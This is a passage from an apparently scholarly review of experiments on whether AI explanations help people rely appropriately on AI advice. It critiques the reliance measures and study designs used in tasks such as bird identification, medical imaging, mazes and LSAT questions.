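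They also take the 71.9% in the prediction-only group as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched 29.6% of the time when the AI was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, which suggests that they were reluctant to switch at all and could barely tell right advice from wrong. With explanations, the rates were 38.9% and 30.5%. That gap is larger, but each of the four rates has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the experiment is too small to rule out that explanations made people somewhat more willing to switch whether or not the AI was right.

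In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) asked 274 people to identify the birds in 12 photographs with help from an AI that was right on seven. Participants saw either the AI's prediction alone or the prediction with one of three explanations: highlighted parts of the photograph, two similar photographs from the AI's training data, or the similar photographs with highlighting.

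| Shown with the prediction | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighting | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Similar photographs with highlighting | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

Final accuracy varied by less than four points, but the reliance measures differed more. People who saw similar photographs, with or without highlighting, corrected more of their mistakes than those who saw highlighting alone. They also gave up more right answers than people who saw no explanation. The share of mistakes corrected and the share of right answers kept add up to about 130% with no explanation and to less with each of the three explanations, so there is no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Similar photographs seem mainly to have made the AI more persuasive.

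In *Who's the Author?* (2025), Bao, Baumler and colleagues asked 95 people to identify who had written a text. No type of explanation improved overall accuracy. Explanations that showed the text rewritten in a different style supported appropriate reliance, but when people saw these together with an explanation of the text's features, they relied too much on the AI and least on themselves. In the bird experiment, self-reliance was also lowest when two explanations were combined, but not significantly lower than with similar photographs alone.

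Casolin and colleagues changed the measures by calculating relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance for each person and then averaging the results, instead of pooling everyone's decisions. Pooling gives people who start with more mistakes more weight in relative AI reliance, and people who start with more right answers more weight in relative self-reliance. Suppose Anna and Ben each start with one mistake that the AI could correct. Anna keeps hers and Ben corrects his, so pooled relative AI reliance is 1/2. If Ben had started with two mistakes and corrected both, it would be 2/3, even though neither person's habits had changed.

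With 12 photographs and an initial accuracy of about 60%, a typical participant had only about three mistakes that the AI's advice could correct and three right answers that it could lead them to abandon, so one decision could change a person's score by a third. Some participants never disagreed with the AI, and Casolin and colleagues gave them a score of 50%, which pulls the averages towards 50%. An experiment needs many disagreements per person, not just many cases, before these measures can describe individuals.

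### Correcting for chance

Campagner and colleagues propose measures of *influence* that use all eight patterns. Their *influence index* is the agreement between a person's final decisions and the AI's advice, corrected for chance, minus the same figure for the person's initial decisions. It is positive if people moved towards the AI, whether or not the AI was right.

They applied the index to four studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's output and then made a final diagnosis. The studies ranged in size from seven orthopaedists judging 12 X-rays to 274 specialists and trainees judging up to 90 endoscopy videos each.

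| Study | Final agreement with the AI | Switched to match the AI, as a share of all cases | Influence index | Appropriate influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 71% | 3% | 0.00 | −0.59 |
| Spinal X-ray | 72% | 19% | 0.27 | −0.22 |
| ECG | 79% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Endoscopy | 81% | 7% | 0.13 | −0.05 |

Clinicians in the MRI and X-ray studies agreed with the AI on almost the same share of cases, but the orthopaedists changed their diagnosis on about one X-ray in five, and the radiologists on about one MRI scan in thirty. The radiologists were 79% accurate without the AI, and the AI was 80% accurate, so they mostly agreed with it because they had reached the same diagnosis independently. Campagner and colleagues broke the MRI results down by type of radiologist and explanation, and found that the index was slightly positive in each subgroup but always lower than in the X-ray study.

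The last column, *appropriate influence*, is meant to show whether people relied on the AI more appropriately than they would have by chance. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative score is worse than chance. The score counts mistakes that people corrected and right answers that they kept. It also uses changes in confidence, which are meant to cover cases where the clinician and the AI initially agreed. If both are right, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician becomes more confident. If both are wrong and the clinician's answer doesn't change, it counts only if she becomes less confident.

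This rule makes the measure hard to interpret. An orthopaedist who is already certain of a correct diagnosis can't become more confident when the AI agrees, so the case counts against her. The estimate of what would happen by chance assumes that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall and never stays the same, so steady confidence pushes the score below zero. In the X-ray study, the odds of a correct diagnosis doubled after clinicians saw the AI's output, but appropriate influence was negative. The influence index is more useful because it depends only on the decisions, though it has to be read alongside accuracy.

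### Does answering first change the result?

All of these measures treat the initial decision as what the person would have decided without the AI. There are several reasons to doubt this.

People sometimes change their minds just because they get a second look. The X-ray study gives a rough idea of how often. The orthopaedists changed 24% of their answers, and 19% of all their answers were switches to the AI's answer. Because the only choices were fracture and no fracture, the other 5% were switches away from the AI's answer. The orthopaedists initially agreed with the AI on an estimated 58% of the X-rays and disagreed on 42%. They changed their minds about 9% of the time when they had agreed with it and 45% of the time when they had disagreed, so second thoughts alone probably don't explain most of the switches. But this calculation rests on only 84 decisions, and people may have fewer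 second thoughts when an AI has just confirmed their answer. It would be better to compare them with a group that decides twice without seeing any AI output.

Initial decisions may also become less independent of the AI over a series of cases. If the loan officer learns from an explanation that missed payments matter more than she thought, her initial decision on the next file may already reflect that lesson. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that explanations work partly by teaching people about the task. Comparing her decisions before and after the advice on a single file would miss the effect of explanations she saw with earlier files.

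Recording an answer before seeing the advice may change how a person responds to it. Early experiments mostly suggested that answering first makes people more independent. Green and Chen (2019) found that people performed better with a two-step procedure than with a one-step procedure that included an explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that answering first reduced overreliance more than adding explanations to a one-step procedure did. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, veterinary radiologists who gave provisional diagnoses first were less likely to agree with the AI. One possible reason is *anchoring*, in which people stay close to an answer they have already given. Schemmer and colleagues think that anchoring may partly explain why their participants corrected so few mistakes.

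A newer experiment suggests the opposite. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. They randomly assigned participants to a one-step or a two-step procedure, with or without an explanation that listed the three most relevant features. Everyone saw the same 15 students, and a simulated AI was wrong about four of them.

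People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction were more likely to accept its wrong predictions, with odds about 1.6 times as high as in the one-step procedure. Spillner and colleagues suggest that participants who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance in either procedure. But the result depends on only four wrong predictions, and a different four might have produced another result. The participants also had no stake in the students' futures.

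Explanations affected how much people said they trusted the AI, but the direction of the effect depended on the procedure. On a five-point scale, average trust in the two-step procedure was 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without them. In the one-step procedure, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. Two experimenters who each used only one of these procedures might have reached opposite conclusions about whether explanations increase trust.

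So the two-step procedure doesn't have a predictable bias that researchers could subtract. If a bank plans to show its officers the AI's output as soon as they open a file, a two-step experiment may overstate or understate how much the officers will rely on it.

### Using other people's decisions instead

A researcher can estimate a person's initial decision instead of asking for it. Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on decisions that other people made without the AI, then using it to predict what each person in a one-step experiment would have decided alone. The interface could then work as it would in a bank, without asking people to commit to an answer first.

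This method is better at estimating averages than at explaining individual decisions. Suppose that 40% of comparable officers refuse a certain loan without the AI, and 60% refuse it when they see the prediction "will default". The prediction has raised the refusal rate by 20 percentage points, but this doesn't show how many officers it affected. It may have switched 20% of them from approval to refusal and affected nobody else, or it may have switched 30% to refusal and 10% to approval. The share affected is 20% only if no officer responds to the prediction by switching to approval.

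Errors in the model can also look like reliance on the AI. If the model wrongly predicts an officer's unaided decision on 20% of files, and she ignores the AI completely, 20% of her decisions will seem to have changed. Some of these will match the AI's prediction and look like switches. Schemmer and colleagues describe both their own procedure and this alternative as approximations, and call for researchers to compare them.

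### Why a switch cannot isolate the explanation

If the AI's prediction and explanation appear together, researchers can't tell how much the explanation affected people's decisions, even if they know exactly what each person would have decided alone.

The explanation can also affect the officer's decision when she doesn't switch. If it lists a feature she knows is irrelevant, she may keep an answer that she would have abandoned after seeing only the prediction. A before-and-after comparison would record this as self-reliance, even though she used the explanation.

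In the X-ray study, the orthopaedists saw the AI's diagnosis and a map of the regions that had influenced it at the same time, so the influence index of 0.27 measures their combined effect. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to either include a group that sees only the prediction after the initial decision or show the prediction and the explanation in separate stages, as the ECG study did.

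The hotel-review experiment had such a group. People who saw highlighted words corrected 38.9% of the mistakes that the AI could have corrected, compared with 29.6% for people who saw only the prediction. If the highlighting never discouraged a correction, about three-quarters of the corrections in the explanation group would have happened without it. In the bird experiment, people who saw highlighting corrected 33.1% of such mistakes, compared with 41.1% for people who saw only the prediction. That difference was not significant, and it provides no evidence that the highlighting led to any of the corrections.

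## Experiments that add one element at a time

A researcher can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction by comparing loan officers' decisions across three versions of the screen. The first shows only the file, the second adds "will default", and the third also adds the list of features. A change in decisions from one version to the next should be due to the element that was added.

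### What each comparison estimates

Suppose a bank randomly divides its officers into four groups. All the officers decide the same applications, and the model predicts default for every application.

| What officers see | Applications refused |
|---|---|
| File | 40% |
| File and prediction | 60% |
| File, prediction and explanation | 66% |
| File and explanation | 54% |

The prediction alone raises refusals by 20 percentage points (60 − 40). Adding the explanation raises them by another 6 points (66 − 60), for a combined effect of 26 points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so apart from chance, these differences come from what the officers saw.

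The last row gives a second estimate of the explanation's effect, 14 points (54 − 40), for officers who don't see the prediction. The explanation adds less when the screen already shows the prediction, because the two influence officers in the same direction and partly repeat each other. No single share of the 26 points can therefore be attributed to the explanation. The 6-point estimate is the relevant one for a bank that already shows predictions and is deciding whether to add a list.

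These comparisons use group averages, so they measure net effects, which can hide changes in both directions. Researchers make the same comparisons for accuracy.

### When the explanation gives the prediction away

Officers who see the file and the explanation, but not the prediction, can infer the prediction from a list of reasons to expect default. Some or all of the 14 points may therefore be the effect of the inferred prediction rather than of the explanation itself.

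How much an explanation reveals about the AI's prediction depends on its form. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) used mazes in which the explanation was a line from the start to the exit that the AI recommended, so anyone who saw the line also learned the prediction. A list of the important features that didn't show whether each one raised or lowered the prediction would reveal less, but it would also explain less.

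A researcher can at least measure the problem by asking a separate group to guess the prediction from the explanation. If their guesses are nearly always right, the group shown only the explanation effectively saw the prediction too. The 6-point comparison doesn't have this problem, because the officers in both conditions know the prediction.

### Separate groups or successive stages

When separate groups each see one version of the screen, experience with one version can't affect decisions made with another. But some officers are better than others, and it takes many people for these differences to average out.

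In a staged experiment, each person decides the same case three times, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and the explanation. Because researchers compare each person's answers with that person's earlier ones, they need fewer participants and can see who changed which answer.

The drawback is that the explanation always comes last. By then, the officer has committed to an answer and decided what to do about the prediction, so an explanation that would have changed her view of the prediction if they had appeared together may not change it. If she changes her answer because of second thoughts, that can also look like an effect of the explanation. Neither of the staged studies described below had a control group that answered three times without seeing an explanation.

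### Early experiments

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with highlighted words as the explanation. Their conditions included explanations without predictions, and heatmaps that shaded words at random. The random shading helps separate the effect of which words are highlighted from the effect of having any highlighting at all.

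In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) reported that people did better with a prediction and an explanation than with a prediction alone. But the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so an explanation that simply persuaded people to follow it would have produced the same gain. Fok and Weld note that in experiments of this kind, people working with the AI never outperformed the AI alone.

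Alufaisan and colleagues ran an experiment with 300 people, 50 in each of six groups. Half of the participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and the other half predicted whether people in census data had a high income. Within each half, one group saw only the case, another also saw the AI's prediction, and the third saw the case, the prediction and an if-then rule that explained it. Each person decided 50 cases and learned after each one whether the answer was right.

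On the income task, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, both groups with AI help were significantly more accurate than the group without it. Adding the rule to the prediction made no significant difference (*p* = 0.28). On the reoffending task, accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. There was little room for a difference, because people working alone were right 63.7% of the time and the AI about 69%. Even someone who followed every prediction would have gained only about five percentage points.

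Participants in this experiment could tell to some extent when the AI was right, but explanations did not significantly affect that ability. The size of the prediction's effect depended on how much better the AI was than the participants, and a study with only one task would not have shown this.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, so blind acceptance couldn't raise accuracy by much. Across three datasets, people with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not increase this improvement, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

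These results suggested that the gains in some earlier studies came from persuasion. They also set a standard for later experiments, which need an AI that people sometimes have good reason to overrule.

### Stages in a visual puzzle

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a staged study and two group comparisons. In the staged study, 27 master's students solved up to 16 puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose the missing panel that completes the pattern in a grid of shapes. Each puzzle had eight options, and each right answer earned 10 shekels.

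The students answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. In one block of puzzles, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answer and a few lines of reasoning. In the other, DCNet, a neural network for this type of puzzle, supplied the answer, and the explanation was a heatmap of the image regions that most affected its score.

| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
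|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The prediction raised accuracy by almost 13 points, but the explanation left it essentially unchanged (*p* = 0.96). Confidence barely changed after the prediction, then rose by 0.2 points after the explanation (*p* = 0.01). A researcher who had asked only about confidence would have wrongly concluded that the explanation improved accuracy. The explanation may not have caused the rise in confidence either, since people may feel surer of an answer when they give it for the third time.

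Explanations could have helped with wrong predictions and hurt with right ones, leaving the average unchanged. Cohen and colleagues checked for this in 206 puzzle attempts. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. Neither result suggests that explanations helped students catch errors, though the study had so few people that it could have missed a moderate effect. Explanations could also have moved students from one wrong answer to another, which is easy with eight options, without changing accuracy.

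When the AI disagreed with them, students who had rated their confidence at 1 before seeing its answer adopted that answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who had rated their confidence at 5. Much of the prediction's effect therefore came from puzzles on which students had been guessing.

Two details of the procedure complicate the results. A block ended as soon as a student had disagreed with the AI four times, so students who often disagreed solved fewer puzzles. All students read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. That figure combined DCNet's 87.9% on a large test set with Claude's 62.5% on 16 puzzles, so it was too low for DCNet and too high for Claude.

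### Stages in a clinic

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on doctors' choices of treatment, reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. According to Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, they found no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

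Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so estimating by eye was new to them. Each clinician judged the same 65 images three times, at least 24 hours apart. They worked alone the first time, saw the model's estimate the second time, and saw both the estimate and an explanation the third time. The explanation paired regions of the image with similar regions in images from the model's training data.

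Clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate (*p* = 0.008), and then to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation (*p* = 0.6). The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better to copy its estimate.

Individual results varied widely around the average. Six clinicians improved when the explanation appeared, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. The mean of the ten changes was −1.4 days, with a standard error of about 1.4, so the results are compatible with either a useful improvement or a slight deterioration. Some of the variation between clinicians may be ordinary fluctuation between sessions.

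For two clinicians, though, the explanation clearly coincided with a change in how they treated the prediction. The share of one clinician's estimates that fell within the model's range rose from 49% to 98% with the explanation. This clinician wrote that seeing where the model was looking had improved their trust and understanding. The other clinician's share dropped from 97% to 69%. They wrote that the explanations had made them lose interest in the algorithm's predictions, so they had stopped revealing them.

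Experiments that add one element at a time assume that people still take in the earlier elements when a new one appears. The second case doesn't fit this assumption, because for this clinician the explanation added in the last stage replaced the prediction.

Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, whereas in the prescribing study perceived usefulness was unrelated to influence. Both results can be true, because an explanation can influence a decision without improving it, but ten people are too few to be sure. Nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as their age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

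### Puzzles and logic questions compared between groups

Cohen and colleagues then compared separate groups of 20 students, again paying them 10 shekels for each right answer. One experiment used visual puzzles and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each student answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them.

Besides accuracy, they measured *agreement with correct predictions* and *error recovery*, the share of wrong predictions that a student replaced with the right answer. Since the AI was right 60% of the time, these two rates determine accuracy:

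accuracy = 0.6 × agreement with correct predictions + 0.4 × error recovery

The puzzle experiment had 100 participants in five groups. One group of students had no AI help and was right 24.6% of the time. The other four groups saw the AI's prediction alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the model's probability for each answer. Their accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the prediction, as in the staged study.

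Students given written explanations agreed with 84.2% of correct predictions and recovered from 16.2% of wrong ones. Students given probabilities agreed with 75.8% of correct predictions and recovered from 37.5% of wrong ones. The written explanations seem to have persuaded students, but the differences in recovery across the four groups fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.055).

The groups also differed in which models and puzzles they saw. Claude produced the written explanations and the predictions that went with them, DCNet produced the heatmaps and probabilities, and the prediction-only group saw five predictions from each model. Cohen and colleagues chose ten puzzles for each condition separately, to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. A difference between the prediction-only group and the written-explanation group could therefore come from the explanation, the model or the puzzles.

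The LSAT experiment was cleaner. All 80 students answered the same ten questions, and ChatGPT-5 supplied all of the predictions.

| Shown with the prediction | Agreement with correct predictions | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

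The language model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points over the prediction alone. Students who saw them did significantly better than every other group and were the only group to beat the AI's 60%. By the formula above, 16 of the 24 points came from following more correct predictions and 8 from correcting more errors. Persuasion alone can't explain this result, because explanations that only made students more willing to accept the AI's answers would have lowered recovery. Students with these explanations still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

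The recovery figures warrant caution. Each rests on 20 students' answers to the same four questions, and explanations of four other mistakes might have been less revealing. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test result, *H*(3) = 22.30, and the same effect size for both recovery and accuracy. Two different outcomes are very unlikely to give identical values, so one is probably a copying error. The advantage in accuracy has separate support from pairwise comparisons between the groups, but the advantage in recovery does not.

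This experiment had no group without AI help. Its results can be used to estimate the effect of adding an explanation to the AI's prediction, but not the effect of showing students the prediction in the first place. They also can't show whether students with explanations did better than both the AI and unaided students.

### Pooled results

One experiment with 20 people per group can't outweigh a long run of null results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers dated between January 2020 and June 2023. Its measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

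People with AI help outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.64, but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. The average gain over people alone was 0.62 across the 142 effect sizes from conditions with explanations and 0.65 across the 228 from conditions without them. Based on these results, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

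But this comparison is mostly between different experiments, with different tasks, participants and AI systems. If researchers tend to add explanations when a task is hard, a real benefit could disappear from the averages. A better estimate would pool only experiments that randomly assigned people to see a prediction with or without an explanation.

The same team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, has the same weakness but found the opposite pattern. AI agents searched for experiments that used generative AI and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The average gain over people alone was 0.53, and it was larger where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

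This fits the LSAT result, and language models may write more useful explanations than older methods produced. The analysis can't confirm that, because it tested many overlapping features of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of tests. It also compares people who had AI help with people who had none, so the gain includes the effect of whatever the AI supplied besides explanations.

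### Two accounts of when explanations help

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people outperform the AI only if it lets them *verify* the AI's prediction, meaning determine whether it is correct. They use the example of a maze. Finding a way through may take a long time, but checking a route someone else has drawn is quick. If the AI's route goes through a wall, the person can reject it and search for another.

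A list of influential features, by contrast, can show the loan officer that the model gave weight to two missed payments, but not whether the applicant will default. No explanation could show that, because the outcome depends partly on future events. The list may expose an obvious mistake, but models often make mistakes for plausible reasons. A model can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and an officer who notices the reason may wrongly reject the answer.

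In support, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments. They judge that explanations allowed verification in five of these, and in all five the combination of person and AI did better than either alone. It did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with just the prediction and the AI's confidence. However, Fok and Weld knew the results when they made these judgements. Without an independent test of whether people can verify an answer, a reviewer could call an explanation verifiable because it worked.

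Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of solving a problem or checking the AI's answer against the ease of accepting that answer. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem unaided, and people also check more when a right answer is worth more to them.

Five experiments with 731 people tested this, using mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. When the AI was wrong, the line it drew went through a wall.

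- **Harder mazes.** The line made no notable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, on a 50 × 50 grid. Accuracy also rose there.
- **Harder explanations.** Written directions such as "left, left, up" led to more overreliance than the line in medium and large mazes, and did no better than the prediction alone.
- **Easier explanations.** When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer.
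- **Higher pay.** People relied less on wrong predictions when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

In the remaining experiment, people put a higher money value on explanations when the mazes were harder and the explanations easier to follow.

These experiments manipulate effort directly, which makes them stronger evidence than a classification of past studies. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the line to help in medium mazes, but it didn't, and they suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough. That may be true, but this kind of after-the-fact explanation can fit almost any null result unless researchers measure effort separately, for example by timing people.

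The two accounts overlap but differ in emphasis. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can help by making verification easier, even if it doesn't make verification complete. Written directions contain everything needed to verify a route, yet people didn't benefit from them. In a small maze, the line is easy to verify but saves little work. Effort explains both results better than verifiability alone. But effort can't help if there is nothing to check. Even a large bonus wouldn't enable a bank's officers to verify a default from a list of features.

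### Do the accounts explain the LSAT result?

At first, the LSAT result seems hard to explain under either account. Fok and Weld classify the explanations Bansal and colleagues used for logic questions as not verifiable. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that reading a written explanation of a text question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so people have little reason to read it.

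The expert explanations in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, which came from Bansal and colleagues' study, fit these expectations fairly well, since accuracy was only seven points higher with them than with the prediction alone. The accounts are less able to explain why ChatGPT-5's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points.

A difference between the prompts may explain this. For the LSAT questions, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four answers, including how it related to the argument. For the visual puzzles, they asked Claude to explain only the answer it thought best. Fok and Weld anticipated that this could matter, using the example of a maze in which a person must find the shortest route to any of three exits. A line showing the route to the recommended exit wouldn't help much, because the person would still have to work out the other two routes.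 They conjecture that lines to all three exits would help, because the person could compare them.

An LSAT question has a similar structure, because the right answer is the best of four. A student who reads a comment on each answer can compare the comments and may notice that the one defending the AI's choice is the weakest. On this reading, the explanations made the prediction easier to verify, but error recovery was only 47.5%, so verification was far from complete.

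The cost account fits if reading four short comments takes less effort than analysing four answers from scratch, which is plausible because Cohen and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions. The probabilities were even quicker to read but didn't raise accuracy. That also makes sense, because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, and a reader can't check a bare number against the question. In the puzzles, a student would have had to translate written reasoning back into shapes and positions, which may have been as much work as solving the puzzle.

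Both readings are guesses made after the result was known. Cohen and colleagues didn't report how long students took, and everyone received the same pay, so the experiment doesn't test the role of effort. The two tasks also differed in the model, the quality of its explanations, and the prompt. A third possibility is that the students checked very little. If the comments made another answer sound better than the AI's official choice, students could have recovered from errors by treating the comments as a second piece of advice.

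An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by keeping the questions and predictions fixed while showing some students comments on all four answers and others a comment on only the predicted answer. If comparison matters, recovery should be lower in the second group. If effort matters, the advantage of full comments should shrink on easy questions and grow with higher pay.

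## Experiments that change what the explanation says

Adding an explanation to the screen also adds text, colour and the impression that someone has thought about the case. When the loan officers in the earlier example saw a list of features beside "will default", refusals rose from 60% to 66%. Refusals might have risen just as much with a list of the wrong features, or with a sentence that gave no reason.

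A researcher can test whether an explanation's content affects decisions by changing only that content and keeping the file and the prediction the same. If loan officers who see "missed payments" listed as a reason decide differently from those who see "postcode", the difference comes from the content. If both groups decide alike, the content made no difference on average, but having an explanation at all still might have. Comparing them with a third group that sees no explanation can show whether it did.

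### Ways for an explanation to be wrong

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) use three criteria for explanations in *Don't Be Fooled*. An explanation is *coherent* if it supports the AI's prediction, *factually correct* if it fits the true answer, and *pertinent* if the features it mentions are present in the instance. Suppose the AI predicts default for an applicant who will repay, and the explanation cites two missed payments that are in the file. The explanation is coherent and pertinent, but it is not factually correct because it supports the wrong answer.

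An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what the model computed. If the model relied on the applicant's postcode but the list shows missed payments, the list is unfaithful even if it meets the other three criteria. An officer can check pertinence against the file, but she has no way to check faithfulness while reviewing a case.

### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation has the form of a reason but contains no information. The idea comes from a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the researcher gave the placebo reason "because I have to make copies".

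Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, ran a similar experiment with a mock-up of a nutrition app. They randomly assigned 30 people to three groups of ten. Everyone chose meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. A second read how the app used the mother's details to calculate calories and nutritional values, and how certain each recommendation was. The third, the placebo group, read that the details were "necessary for the algorithm" and that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm".

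| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations (median, 1–5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Found that explanations made the algorithm more understandable (median, 1–5) | 1 | 4 | 5 |

On the other six questions about trust and understanding, the placebo and real explanations had the same median. If we take these results at face value, four in ten people chose the salad because they were given an explanation, and no additional people chose it because of what the explanation said.

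The groups are too small to support that conclusion. With ten people in each, the true rates for placebo and real explanations could differ by 40 percentage points in either direction. Even the gap between zero and four people would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The placebo also had some content. It promised the best result, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted that for the mother. In the real-explanation group, the four who chose the salad cited the app's high certainty, which is a confidence figure rather than a reason. No meal was the right answer, so the experiment can't show whether following the app was a mistake.

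Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers compare real explanations with a placebo as well as with no explanation. The difference between real and placebo then estimates the effect of the explanation's content, and the difference between placebo and no explanation estimates the effect of having any explanation at all. The placebo should be about as long as the real text, which it wasn't in the nutrition app.

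Empty or unfounded reasons don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but not faithful to the model. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation. People often have opinions about songs, and a specific reason may have given them something to disagree with.

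### Random and meaningless highlights

Random highlighting, which Lai and Tan used in their hotel-review experiment, still shows people highlights, but they are unrelated to the model. It is less neutral than a placebo sentence because people can see when a highlight makes no sense. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations that either made sense to a human or didn't. People who saw the less meaningful explanations significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they could observe how often it was right.

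If random highlights make people less likely to follow an AI's advice, comparing real highlights with random ones overstates the influence of the real ones. Suppose an AI advises loan officers to refuse a set of applications, and they refuse 66% with real highlights, 60% with no highlights and 55% with random ones. The gap between real and random highlights is 11 percentage points, but adding real highlights where there were none would raise refusals by only 6 points.

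### Crossing right and wrong predictions with right and wrong explanations

Researchers can study misleading explanations by varying the correctness of the prediction and of the explanation separately. Suppose a bank shows its officers equal numbers of applications for each of the four combinations of right or wrong prediction and right or wrong explanation. A right explanation lists entries from the file that support the prediction, and a wrong one lists entries that don't. The table gives the share of decisions that follow the prediction.

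| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right prediction | 85% | 65% | +20 points |
| Wrong prediction | 65% | 45% | +20 points |

Each row shows the effect of the explanation's content with the correctness of the prediction held constant. Here the effect is 20 points in both rows, so the officers clearly respond to what the list contains. But right explanations make them follow wrong predictions more often by the same amount as correct ones, so overall accuracy doesn't change. With right explanations, they decide correctly on 85% of the applications in the top row and 35% of those in the bottom row, or 60% overall. With wrong explanations, the figures are 65% and 55%, which also average 60%.

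Suppose instead that right explanations help officers catch wrong predictions, so that the bottom row becomes 45% and 65%. The effect of content is then +20 points for right predictions and −20 for wrong ones. The average effect over all applications is zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that nobody used the list. The *interaction*, the difference between the two effects, is 40 points. Accuracy is 70% with right explanations and 50% with wrong ones.

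An interaction is harder to detect than an average effect. If the cells are the same size and equally variable, the interaction's standard error is twice as large, so a researcher needs four times as many decisions to measure it as precisely.

### Bird identification with all four combinations

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested all four combinations of right and wrong AI answers with right and wrong explanations. They recruited 136 people, many of them through birding and conservation groups, and used a quiz to divide them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each person identified 12 birds, first alone and then with the AI's answer and an explanation. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about the other six. In each group of six, three explanations were right and three were wrong.

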